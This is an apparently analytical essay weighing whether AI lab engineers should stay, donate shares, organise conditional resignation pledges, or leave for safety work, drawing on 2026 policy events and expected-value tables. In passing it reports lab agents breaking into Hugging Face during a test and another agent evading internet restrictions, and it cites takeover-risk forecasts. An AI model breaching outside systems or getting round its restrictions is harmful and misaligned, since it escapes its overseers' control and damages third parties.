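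Some work will probably remain short of money. One person in the field thinks charities that do safety research have plenty, while groups that lobby for new laws still struggle to raise money. Anthropic's match worsens this imbalance by favoring gifts to charities. An engineer who gives unmatched money to a lobbying group may do more good than a colleague who gives four times as much to a well-funded research group.

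### Giving after leaving

Someone who has already earned shares doesn't have to stay to donate them. OpenAI's November 2025 donation round was open to both current and former staff. Former employees of a private company may have to wait for the next round, but those of a listed company can give their shares away once any transfer restrictions end. Anyone leaving Anthropic should first check whether the company will match shares donated after their last day, since the match for early staff is worth up to three times the gift.

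The right comparison is therefore between leaving now with the vested shares and staying for the unvested ones. The engineer with the $2.4 million grant, who has worked at a lab for 18 months, can leave with $900,000 of shares and donate them, which would pay for 1.9 staff-years of safety work. If she stays another 30 months and also donates the remaining $1.5 million, she pays for 3.2 more. But if she left, she could do 2.5 years of safety work herself in that time. Ignoring tax and any change in the share price, staying therefore gains 0.7 staff-years, but only if she gives away every share and does almost no harm at work. A 1:1 match on a quarter of the remaining shares would raise the gain to about 1.5 staff-years.

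Someone whose shares have risen sharply can fund far more. An Anthropic employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 may be vesting nearly $1.4 million a month. Without any donation match, a year of that would pay for about 36 staff-years, far more work than one person could do. If he gives most of the money away quickly, to groups that can use it, he has a serious argument for staying another year, unless his work is unusually dangerous.

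But he probably already has more than $30 million in vested shares. If he hasn't yet found good uses for that money, he could spend the next year finding them instead of earning more shares, which will add little.

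## Acting with colleagues and through institutions

An engineer who resigns alone usually gives up a lot and changes the lab very little. The engineer with the $2.4 million grant forfeits $1.5 million of it by leaving after 18 months, and the lab loses perhaps a third or a half of one person's work. If a hundred engineers left in the same week, the lab would lose far more than a hundred times as much, because it couldn't replace that many people quickly and the remaining staff couldn't cover for them.

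The companies have a similar problem with each other, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, everyone would be better off if they all held back, but each does better by pressing on, whatever the others do. Staff and companies can get out of it only if they act together or a government makes them all act at once.

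### Conditional pledges

A conditional pledge is a promise to do something if enough other people promise it too. Suppose 300 engineers run a lab's pretraining, each would lose $1.5 million in shares by leaving, and training would stop if 150 of them left. An engineer promises to resign if at least 150 colleagues have signed by the end of March. She would lose her shares only if enough engineers had signed to stop the training. If she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of that, signing has an expected cost of $150,000, a tenth of the cost of resigning now.

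Some difficulties remain:

- Signers may not keep their promise. The Free State Project asked libertarians to promise to move to New Hampshire within five years of the 20,000th signature, which it got in 2016. Only a minority had moved by the end of the five years.
- The lab can pay people to withdraw. If exactly 150 engineers sign, one generous bonus defeats the pledge, so the organisers need a margin. They could also ask a lawyer to keep the names secret until enough people have signed.
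- An engineer who wants the training to stop would still prefer that 150 other people gave up their shares.
- Stopping one lab helps its rivals. A pledge that takes effect only if enough people sign at three labs avoids this, but if each lab had a separate 20 percent chance, all three would succeed less than 1 percent of the time. In practice, news of signatures at one lab would probably encourage people at the others.

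Organisers would also need legal advice. American labour law protects many employees who act together over their working conditions, but it excludes most managers and may not cover protests about dangers to people outside the company.

In 2025, an Anthropic employee wrote that they would probably quit if many people at rival labs felt the same way, though they were only about 70 percent confident that a long moratorium would be an improvement. Their reason for being willing to quit came from decision theory. People who reason alike tend to reach the same decision, so each can choose as if choosing for the whole group. But the employee didn't believe that any sizeable group at another lab was reasoning this way, and compared the situation to playing against an opponent who always defects. A conditional pledge is meant for this problem, because it would have let the employee rely on a count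 of signatures instead of a guess about people at other labs.

Nobody seems to have organised such a pledge for lab resignations. The closest thing in AI campaigning is probably a promise by supporters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to march in Washington if 100,000 people sign up. Marching is a far smaller sacrifice than quitting a lab job.

Companies could also make conditional promises. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have labs pause together when tests found dangerous abilities in a model. In a survey it cites, 93 percent of 51 experts agreed that a lab should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but agreeing in a survey is much easier than pausing while a competitor keeps training.

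### Three collective actions

Technology workers have acted together on a large scale at least three times in ways that bear on this choice:

| Action | Who took part | What they wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff against Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 signed, roughly 5 percent of the workforce; about a dozen resigned | An end to a Pentagon contract and a promise never to build warfare technology | Google let the contract expire and ruled out AI for weapons, until 2025 |
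| OpenAI staff, November 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 | The return of Sam Altman and the resignation of the board | Altman returned within five days and most of the board left |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | More than 1,200 employees of several labs | American support for an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development | Two labs endorsed it; no new law by early December |

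Project Maven used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million to Google, which had more than $100 billion in annual revenue, so meeting the protesting staff's demand would cost the company little. Google met it within about two months. But other companies, including Palantir, took over work on Maven, and Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons in February 2025. By July 2026, Alex Turner was resigning from Google DeepMind over a new Pentagon contract. The protest succeeded in changing Google's policy for almost seven years, but Google could reverse the policy on its own because no law or contract required the company to keep it.

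The OpenAI staff had much more leverage. They threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, so the board faced losing nearly all its staff. LatestLY's *OpenAI Layoffs 2024* (2024) also connects Altman's return with most employees' threat to quit. This is the clearest evidence that a mass threat to leave a lab can work, but the staff used it to restore the chief executive, overriding the board that was supposed to be able to remove him.

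The employees also had a financial reason to make the threat. OpenAI was arranging a sale of staff shares that valued the company at $86 billion, and the dismissal had put the sale in doubt. Employees who threatened to quit unless their lab slowed down would risk lowering the value of their own shares, and competitors would have no obvious reason to hire them all. A campaign for a slowdown is therefore likely to get far less than 90 percent support.

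### The July 2026 letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement, warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. It adds that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow the whole field. Its signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

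The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said many of those he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, with support from a third party when the time came, rather than a pause now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The modest request attracted signers who disagree about whether to slow or stop AI development. Neel Nanda, who had declined to call for a ban, signed because he thought having the option was obviously good. Leo Gao, who thinks the world must slow the race to survive, also signed, as did Vie McCoy, who opposed stopping. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the organisers had said about as much as they could without losing signatures.

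Nate Soares of MIRI called the statement decent by the standards of 2024 but said it still played down the danger. He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2 percent or a 90 percent chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and its engineers wouldn't begin a joint statement by promising better commutes. He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks", because a politician could take it to mean the latest security breach when a signatory meant human extinction.

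Soares has a point, because the vague wording that lets people sign also makes the list of signatures hard to interpret. A legislator can't tell from it how many signatories would support stopping a particular training run.

The support was also uneven. Andrew Trask compared the signatures on the first evening with employee numbers on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
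|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8 percent |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3 percent |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9 percent |

LinkedIn totals are rough, and junior staff may have heard about the letter later than senior staff. Mowshowitz noticed that far more than 4 percent of the best-known people had signed, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. He also noticed that xAI was missing.

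Signing was fairly safe for most people, since both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Even so, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the first day's list, lists 267 anonymous signatories among 1,134. Nearly a quarter withheld their names from a request that their employers supported. Organisers of anything more demanding would need a reliable way to verify people without publicly identifying them.

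Daniel Kokotajlo became more optimistic about the future after the letter, partly because he hadn't known that so many people would sign. For an employee who had assumed that colleagues at rival labs didn't care, the number of signatures was probably the most useful information in the letter.

### Joseph Rotblat

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat is the best-known example of someone who quit a dangerous project on his own. He was working in Britain when he joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and he moved to its laboratory at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. He left that December, after learning that Germany had given up its attempt, and agreed not to tell his colleagues why. The work continued without him, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan the following August.

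Some who stayed tried to influence how the government used the bomb. In July 1945, 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition urging President Truman not to use it unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. The petition never reached him. Neither leaving quietly nor petitioning from inside changed how the bomb was used that summer.

Rotblat had more influence later, as part of a group. In 1955 he signed a manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein about the danger of nuclear war. He then helped organise the first Pugwash conference, which brought 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War to Nova Scotia in 1957. The conferences gave Soviet and Western scientists a private way to discuss arms control, and many people credit them with helping to prepare the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel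 Peace Prize in 1995.

His resignation gave him moral authority, but the conferences also depended on physicists who had kept working on weapons and could explain what treaty monitoring would have to detect. The first meeting took place more than twelve years after he left, and an engineer who expects very powerful AI by 2029 can't wait that long.

Rotblat's reason for leaving may be more useful to lab staff than his later career. He joined the Manhattan Project because he feared Germany would build an atomic bomb, and he left when he learned that Germany wasn't close. Most of his colleagues heard the same news and stayed, and he later wrote that the reason they gave most often was scientific curiosity. An engineer who justifies working at a lab by what a competitor might do can decide in advance what news about that competitor would make them leave.

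### Protection for staff who report a danger

The open letter that Kokotajlo helped organise in 2024 also complained that confidentiality agreements kept staff from raising concerns outside their companies, as South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses part of that complaint. It forbids AI developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with the power to act. A contract can't take this right away. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

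The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a pretraining engineer who notices something alarming may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects a wider range of staff, but mainly when they report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. Training a model that might be uncontrollable in two years does not clearly break any law.

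The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would cover more people. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI security weaknesses or legal violations to regulators, Congress or their managers, and let them claim back their jobs and twice their lost pay. It does not appear to have become law. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reported no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown in September.

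EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They may help staff at a lab's office in Dublin or Paris, but not those at Google DeepMind in London.

### What the companies have to do

Most of the institutions meant to restrain the labs combine some compulsion with a good deal of trust:

| Institution | What it compels | What it leaves to goodwill |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Publishing a safety framework and following it; reporting serious incidents to the state | How strict the framework is |
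| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | Similar publication, and incident reports within 72 hours | Whether to slow down after an incident |
| SB 315, Illinois | Outside audits as well as publication | Doing more than the auditor has to check |
| EU AI Act | Assessing and reducing severe risks from the most powerful models on the European market, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover | Much of what happens to a model that never leaves the company |
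| Embedded evaluators | Only what each company's contract provides | Whether to invite them, and whether to invite them back |
| White House accord | Nothing that a court could enforce | Everything in it |

The state laws mainly require companies to disclose their plans and follow them. This helps employees who write those plans, because the company can now get into legal trouble for ignoring them. But a company can comply by publishing an undemanding framework. Lawfare notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act limit their provisions to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold that covers all the best-known labs and exempts most small ones. Start-ups dispute that the exemption frees them from the cost of complying.

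Anthropic supported all three state laws. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei has since decided that transparency is no longer enough. He wants mandatory testing by outsiders and an agency that can block dangerous models, much as the American aviation regulator can ground unsafe aircraft. The lead lawmakers behind the three laws also want more, although they had just passed the strongest AI safety laws in the country. In a letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) site, they called on the labs to pace development together, which they thought was likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

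The EU has stronger formal powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about the largest models and, in serious cases, order a company to withdraw one. But these rules mostly apply when a company puts a model on the market, so they would do little about one that is still inside the lab. OpenAI described the model in the Hugging Face attack as an internal research prototype that it never meant to release.

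The White House accord of 29 September 2026 committed Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to arrange outside checks, among other things. President Trump called it "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Mishandling Of Sensitive Information* reported some technology experts' objection that the accord relied heavily on the companies regulating themselves. Still, staff can quote this public promise when an employer resists an audit, which helps somewhat in an internal argument.

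Companies can also support a rule in public while opposing it in private. In Axios, New York Assemblymember Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Employees are well placed to ask about this because they have access to the people who direct the lobbyists.

### How far embedded evaluators can help

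Evaluators who work inside a lab can check claims that no legislator could, but much of what they can do depends on the company's consent. Anthropic, for example, decides which of three tiers each of its evaluators belongs in. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, evaluators in the lowest tier need permission to publish, those in the middle tier get more information and don't need permission, and METR is so far the only one in the highest tier.

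An assessment that METR began before this arrangement shows that a company can hold back important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported, although Amodei had called for a slowdown during the assessment. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

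Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that explaining exactly what was speeding up the research would have been commercially harmful and shown competitors how to go faster. The second reason is a good one and would apply to a government inspector too. But an inspector with legal powers could at least show the full evidence to other officials without asking the company.

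### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information, some of it connected with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, all of whom had been posting about AI risk. Three weeks earlier, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

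Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI disputed the researchers' account, saying that the dismissals weren't about safety concerns or speaking out and that it couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust.

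Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three researchers shared. A lab needs rules about what employees can share, since a leaked training method could help careless developers. But OpenAI hasn't said what the three disclosed, so their former colleagues can't tell what is safe to discuss with an evaluator. The three said in their letter that the company's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

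SB 53 might not have helped them, because it protects reports to public authorities and to responsible people inside the company, and METR is a private non-profit. An employee who works with an outside evaluator should therefore get written permission specifying what they can share and with whom. Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to METR's team as they would to alignment colleagues, but even there a written rule would be safer.

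### What moved the labs between July and October 2026

The labs changed their behaviour more in these four months than in the previous few years:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during a test |
| 28 July | Lab employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| August | OpenAI pauses part of its training for two weeks; METR publishes its investigation of the attack |
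| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace and promises to let evaluators in; Altman agrees within hours |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models after another agent gets around internet restrictions, and cancels the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| 1 October | OpenAI confirms the three dismissals |
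| 3 October | David Robinson publishes his reasons for leaving OpenAI |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that METR has begun work inside the company |

The order of events in the list doesn't show that each one caused the next. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, published two days after Amodei's essay, implies something like such a chain. It opens by saying that, following the resignation of a leading Anthropic researcher, several chief executives had suddenly begun calling for a slowdown. The order is right, but it isn't enough to show that Coxon caused those calls.

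There are good reasons to doubt that Coxon was the main cause. Amodei had signed the employees' letter six weeks before Coxon resigned. Altman said that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks". Four days is also probably too short for a company to design a plan for giving outsiders access to its systems, though bad publicity might lead it to publish an existing plan sooner.

Amodei himself gave two reasons. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also cited the Hugging Face attack, and feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He didn't mention the resignation as a reason, but an executive would rarely admit to being pushed by a former employee,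 so his silence is weak evidence that it didn't influence him.

The link between the attack and OpenAI's first pause is much better supported. Axios reports that the attack prompted the pause, and OpenAI had lost control of its agents and needed to fix the problem before it could safely continue. The late September pause also followed a specific failure. In both cases the company had an immediate practical reason to stop, which no open letter had given it.

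The employees' letter may have influenced the proposals more than the decision to act. Amodei reused the letter's title and linked to its website. He also knew that hundreds of his staff had already supported a slower pace. Supporting one himself would have been harder at a company where nobody had signed.

The order in which the labs acted fits the idea that staff opinion mattered. Anthropic had the highest share of signatories and was the first to promise access to evaluators. OpenAI had the next highest share and followed. But the same pattern would appear if Anthropic had hired more worried people and had a more worried chief executive. xAI is a partial exception, since Elon Musk backed Amodei even though Mowshowitz found nobody from xAI on the list. Musk's support was limited, though. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step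 Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold new abilities back from the public.

Money could also explain some of the timing. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for caution might have reassured investors or regulators. The White House also had reasons to want an agreement it could announce. Separating these influences would require dated drafts of the essay, board minutes, or testimony from people who were present.

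By the end of November, Amodei no longer thought voluntary steps were enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how quickly companies could use AI to develop more AI. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called this an attempt at regulatory capture, meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. That is a fair concern about audits, which cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. Amodei also wants to let states pass stricter laws and to keep companies liable for harm, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Sacks's concern applies less to these two positions, because neither would protect Anthropic.

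### How careers and institutions depend on each other

A law on auditing achieves little if nobody competent will do the audits. METR has six people inside Anthropic, which has about 5,300 employees. They can't read every document or follow every training run, so they need people who know where to look, including engineers who built such systems before joining METR. State governments need similar people to judge whether a company's safety framework is serious.

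The evaluators also need people who stay, because a former employee's knowledge goes out of date. Someone still on the pretraining team can point out that a test left out the most worrying version of a model. If every engineer who would do this resigned, METR's access would be much less useful. An engineer who is about to leave can help by introducing the evaluators to a colleague who shares their concerns and knows the rules on what staff can disclose.

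Institutions in turn affect which career choices make sense. Whistleblower protection makes it less risky to stay and object, and a well-funded evaluator or regulator offers useful work to people who leave. A company decision can also move far more people than a single resignation. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that when Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, it had already moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. Those engineers kept all their shares. But the company can move them back unless a law gives it a reason to keep them there.

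Recruits have some influence too. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would mislead rivals about what matters to recruits. People who are leaving a lab have less reason to flatter it. If ten engineers leave in the same year and each tells the company that an independent audit would have persuaded them to stay, its managers can see how many engineers they lost by refusing one.

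## Putting the estimates together and deciding

An engineer who has worked through the job, the replacement, the alternatives and the money has several estimates in different units. She can compare them by converting them all into years of a typical outside safety researcher's work. If her job does a harm of 1 each year, such a researcher would need a year to undo each year's harm.

### A calculation for two engineers

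Suppose two engineers work at the same lab. One trains its largest models, and a safety group that has struggled to find someone like her has offered her a post. The other maintains the billing system, and the group that might hire him has several other good applicants. Every input below is an assumption, and nobody has measured any of them:

| Assumed input, per year | Pretraining engineer | Billing engineer |
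|---|---|---|
| Harm the job does (*h*) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Share of that harm that stops if the engineer leaves | one third | one third |
| Donations while staying | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output in outside research | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Share of that output nobody else would supply (*c*) | one half | one fifth |

The one-third comes from the labour-market model with elasticities of 1 and 2. The 0.5 is the number of people that about $232,000 would fund at AVERI's cost per person.

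Staying is worth the donations minus the harm that would otherwise have stopped, or 0.5 − *h*/3. Leaving is worth 1.5 × *c*. The results are:

| | Staying | Leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining engineer | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Billing engineer | 0.43 | 0.30 |

The much-debated value of *h* doesn't change the pretraining engineer's answer. Even if her job did no harm, staying would be worth only the 0.5 she donates, less than the 0.75 her outside work is worth. Staying would be better only if her donations were worth more than 1.08, or about $500,000 a year at the same price. Some Anthropic staff can give far more than that, so their answer depends on whether safety groups could use the money.

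The billing engineer should leave if *h* exceeds 0.6, three times his estimate. That threshold depends on how replaceable he is. It would rise to 1 if only a fifth of his harm would stop when he left, and fall to 0.25 if four fifths would stop.

He should also allow for being badly wrong about *h*. Suppose he thinks *h* has a 90 percent chance of being 0.2 and a 10 percent chance of being 5, because the revenue he helps collect may pay for a much more dangerous model. The average is then 0.68, which makes leaving slightly better than staying. He would miss this if he used only the most likely value, 0.2.

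The other important input is *c*. With these assumptions, if more than a third of the outside work is counterfactual, leaving is better even if the present job does no harm. Benjamin Todd, the co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave evidence for both high and low values in its May 2026 interview with him. He said METR had about 30 excellent projects and enough staff for only one or two of them in the next quarter, which suggests a high *c* for an engineer METR wants to hire. But he also warned that many safety jobs are very competitive, and *c* is low for someone who would only narrowly beat the next applicant.

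### A safety job at the same lab

Either engineer might instead move to a safety team at the lab. Suppose this work has the same counterfactual output as outside research, and the engineer keeps making the same donations. The job may also do harm, for example by making the lab's products easier to sell. If *e* is the part of that harm that wouldn't happen without the engineer, the inside job is worth 1.5 × *c* + 0.5 − *e*, so it beats outside research only if *e* is below 0.5.

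That isn't enough to show that the billing engineer should transfer. If *e* were 0.4, the inside safety job would be worth 0.40, which is more than the 0.30 he could achieve outside but less than the 0.43 he gets by staying where he is. Transferring is his best option only if the side effects are below about 0.37. For the pretraining engineer, whose safety work is worth more, the relevant threshold is 0.5.

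Safety work may not be equally productive inside and outside the lab. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast interview from May 2026, Todd says the labs are among the best places in the world for technical alignment research, partly because researchers there can get their ideas into the product. He adds that Redwood Research, which is outside the labs, did pioneering work on controlling AI systems. If an engineer would do 0.3 more counterfactual work inside, the lab job could have side effects of up to 0.8 and still beat the outside job.

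### What the sum leaves out

Todd thinks rough numbers are worth having because careers can differ enormously in their effects, but he said in SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* that nobody can make a precise model of every path. The difference between 0.43 and 0.30 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs, so the billing engineer should treat the options as tied and decide on other grounds. The pretraining engineer's result is more robust because it holds even if any one of her assumptions changes a lot.

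The sum also lets donations offset harm. Anyone who objects on principle to taking part should rule out the job before calculating anything. Others would accept the trade but reject the discount for replaceability, because they think people are fully responsible for the harm they cause. If the billing engineer agreed with them, he would subtract the full 0.2 instead of a third of it, and his two options would tie at 0.30. His choice therefore depends on how he answers Bernard Williams's question about George the chemist.

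Duties to family can't be measured in researcher-years. A father with little in savings, whose child's treatment depends on his health insurance, may reasonably stay for another year even when the estimates favour leaving. But he should write this down as his reason. If he tells himself instead that he's staying because the job is good for the world, he'll have no reason to reconsider when the treatment ends.

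Burnout matters partly because the calculation covers only one year. Todd says most people can't keep working at a company whose mission they disagree with and tend to quit within a couple of years. Suppose the billing engineer lasts two years and then needs a year to recover. His 0.43 a year becomes 0.87 over three years, an average of 0.29 a year, which is slightly less than he could do outside. Safety jobs can also wear people out, so he should allow for burnout in both estimates.

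Public advocacy is the hardest option to include in this comparison, because most attempts change very little and a few change a great deal. Suppose a public resignation has a one-in-200 chance of leading to a law worth 400 years of research. The average is 2 years, which is higher than for every other option so far. If the chance is one in 2,000, the average is 0.2 years, which is lower than for almost all of them. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart in advance. On these assumptions, the engineer achieves either 400 years or nothing, never the average. The average also leaves out the chance that the resignation backfires.

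An engineer considering advocacy can instead ask what she knows that the public doesn't, who could act on it, and whether she could accept it if nothing happened. When Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign his exit agreement, he could know that he wanted to keep the right to speak even though he couldn't predict the result.

Using a year of typical outside research as the unit assumes that safety research works. According to Todd, much of the disagreement about lab jobs comes from how likely people think a catastrophe is. Those who think it very likely and see little hope in alignment research tend to want an indefinite pause, and think that working at a lab doesn't help bring one about. For them, a year of outside research is worth very little too, so they should compare the lab with a campaign or a government job.

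### When powerful AI arrives

The sum also depends on when very powerful AI arrives. At the early end of current forecasts, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028, and Todd thinks many people at the labs share that view. Toby Ord writes in *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, that even people known for expecting slow progress now often talk about human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. These forecasts are about slightly different events, since AI could automate AI research before it matched people at everything else.

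Ord thinks most people shouldn't feel they have to pick a winner in this debate. Forecasters with strong views are uncertain too. As Todd remembers it, *AI 2027* gives a range of about 2027 to 2050, with a 10 percent chance of a later date.

Todd plans around three scenarios:

- The labs build an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, and more general AI follows by about 2030.
- The same thing happens more slowly, with the automated researcher arriving in the early 2030s.
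- The current methods stop working or become too expensive, and progress stalls for perhaps several decades.

Donations probably lose the most value if the date is early, because a group needs time to turn money into experienced staff. Suppose the billing engineer's donations are worth 0.5 if powerful AI arrives in the 2030s or later, but only 0.1 if it arrives by the end of 2028. His outside work is worth 0.30 either way. These are more assumptions, but they let him put in a forecast:

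| Chance of arrival by the end of 2028 | Staying | Leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 33 percent | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 60 percent, as in Clark's forecast | 0.19 | 0.30 |

He should therefore leave if he thinks the early date has more than a one-in-three chance. If finding and learning the new job would take him six months, the threshold rises to a little over 40 percent, because six months is a quarter of the two years left before the early date.

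*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from Forethought, which studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, supports the general pattern. It compares how much a given effort could achieve if AI research were fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. For reducing the risk of an AI takeover, it finds that direct work probably achieves most if automation is only a few years away, while money achieves most if automation is closer to ten years away. In the short scenario, the field would lack people more than money, and it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively in time.

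The note also challenges the common view that people should act as though the earliest date is right because the danger is greatest then. Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable if automation came in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a very sudden change makes it easier for a few people to seize power. At the upper end of that range, reducing the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as reducing it by 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought calls the work rough and isn't very confident in it, but thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well be able to reduce the risk by at least that much more in the 2027 case. Many lab engineers are in a similar position.

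Todd similarly advises that young people should generally plan for the middle scenario, while established people, who have less to gain from more preparation, can concentrate on the early one. A student who might not graduate before 2029 can do little about an early arrival, and might be 10 or 100 times more useful after a decade of working up through government. A senior lab engineer counts as established if she moves to an evaluator, but she is closer to the student if she moves into policy, where she has no contacts or record.

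Even a short horizon leaves some room for training. Todd reckons that a year spent becoming 20 percent more productive makes up for the lost work in four or five years. He also points out that the horizon that matters for a career is the period in which a person can do the most good, which probably includes the years just after very powerful AI arrives. An engineer who expects that arrival in 2029 may therefore still have use for new skills in 2030. Todd suggests that everyone plan at least five or ten years ahead.

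### How to decide

An engineer should begin by writing down what would make her leave, while nothing in particular is forcing the decision. Each condition should describe something that another person could check:

- The lab releases a model without a safeguard that its own published policy requires.
- By 1 June, her manager hasn't agreed a date for her move to the safety team.
- Most of her work over the past six months has gone into the next release.
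- An outside group offers her a post that it has been unable to fill for three months.

A commenter replying to Holly Elmore's argument against lab jobs suggested setting yellow lines, which would make the engineer seriously reconsider staying if crossed, and red lines, which would commit her to leaving. In the list above, the missing safeguard might be a red line and the work on the next release a yellow one. The commenter also suggested announcing the lines publicly, which makes them harder to move but may annoy an employer.

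Joe Carlsmith published a condition of this kind before he started at Anthropic. He said he would see it as a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from doing roughly the amount and type of public writing he wanted. Readers can partly check this from what he publishes. He also said he hoped he would admit it and leave if he concluded that the move was a mistake, but only he can tell whether he has reached that conclusion.

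She should also write down her reasons for staying. Todd finds it suspiciously convenient when people conclude that their most useful job is at a famous, fast-growing company that pays very well. He wants them to have a concrete strategy and to be able to explain why it has to happen there. "I'm getting the monitoring team to log every internal agent by March" is a strategy in a way that "I'm a voice for caution" isn't, because people could see if it failed.

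Then she should show both lists to people who don't gain from her answer. 80,000 Hours says managers and colleagues are mostly sincere when they describe the good the company does, but warns that the company has selected people who believe in it. It advises staff to keep friends whose incomes don't depend on the company's success. Outside advisers can have a stake too. An evaluator may want to hire her, and someone who resigned last year may want her to make the same choice. A friend who knows nothing about AI can't judge *h*, but may notice that she has complained about the same manager for two years, or that her reasons for staying have changed three times.

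She can test the alternative before resigning. In two weeks of leave, she can reproduce a published evaluation on a model anyone can download, or draft a short policy memo, and then ask someone in the field for blunt comments. She should first check whether her contract gives the lab rights over work she does in her own time. Todd also recommends asking people at an organisation what a candidate could do in the next three months to have the best chance of a job there. Qureshi (2026), who interviewed him, lists this along with taking a short introductory course and applying for one of the growing number of fellowships.

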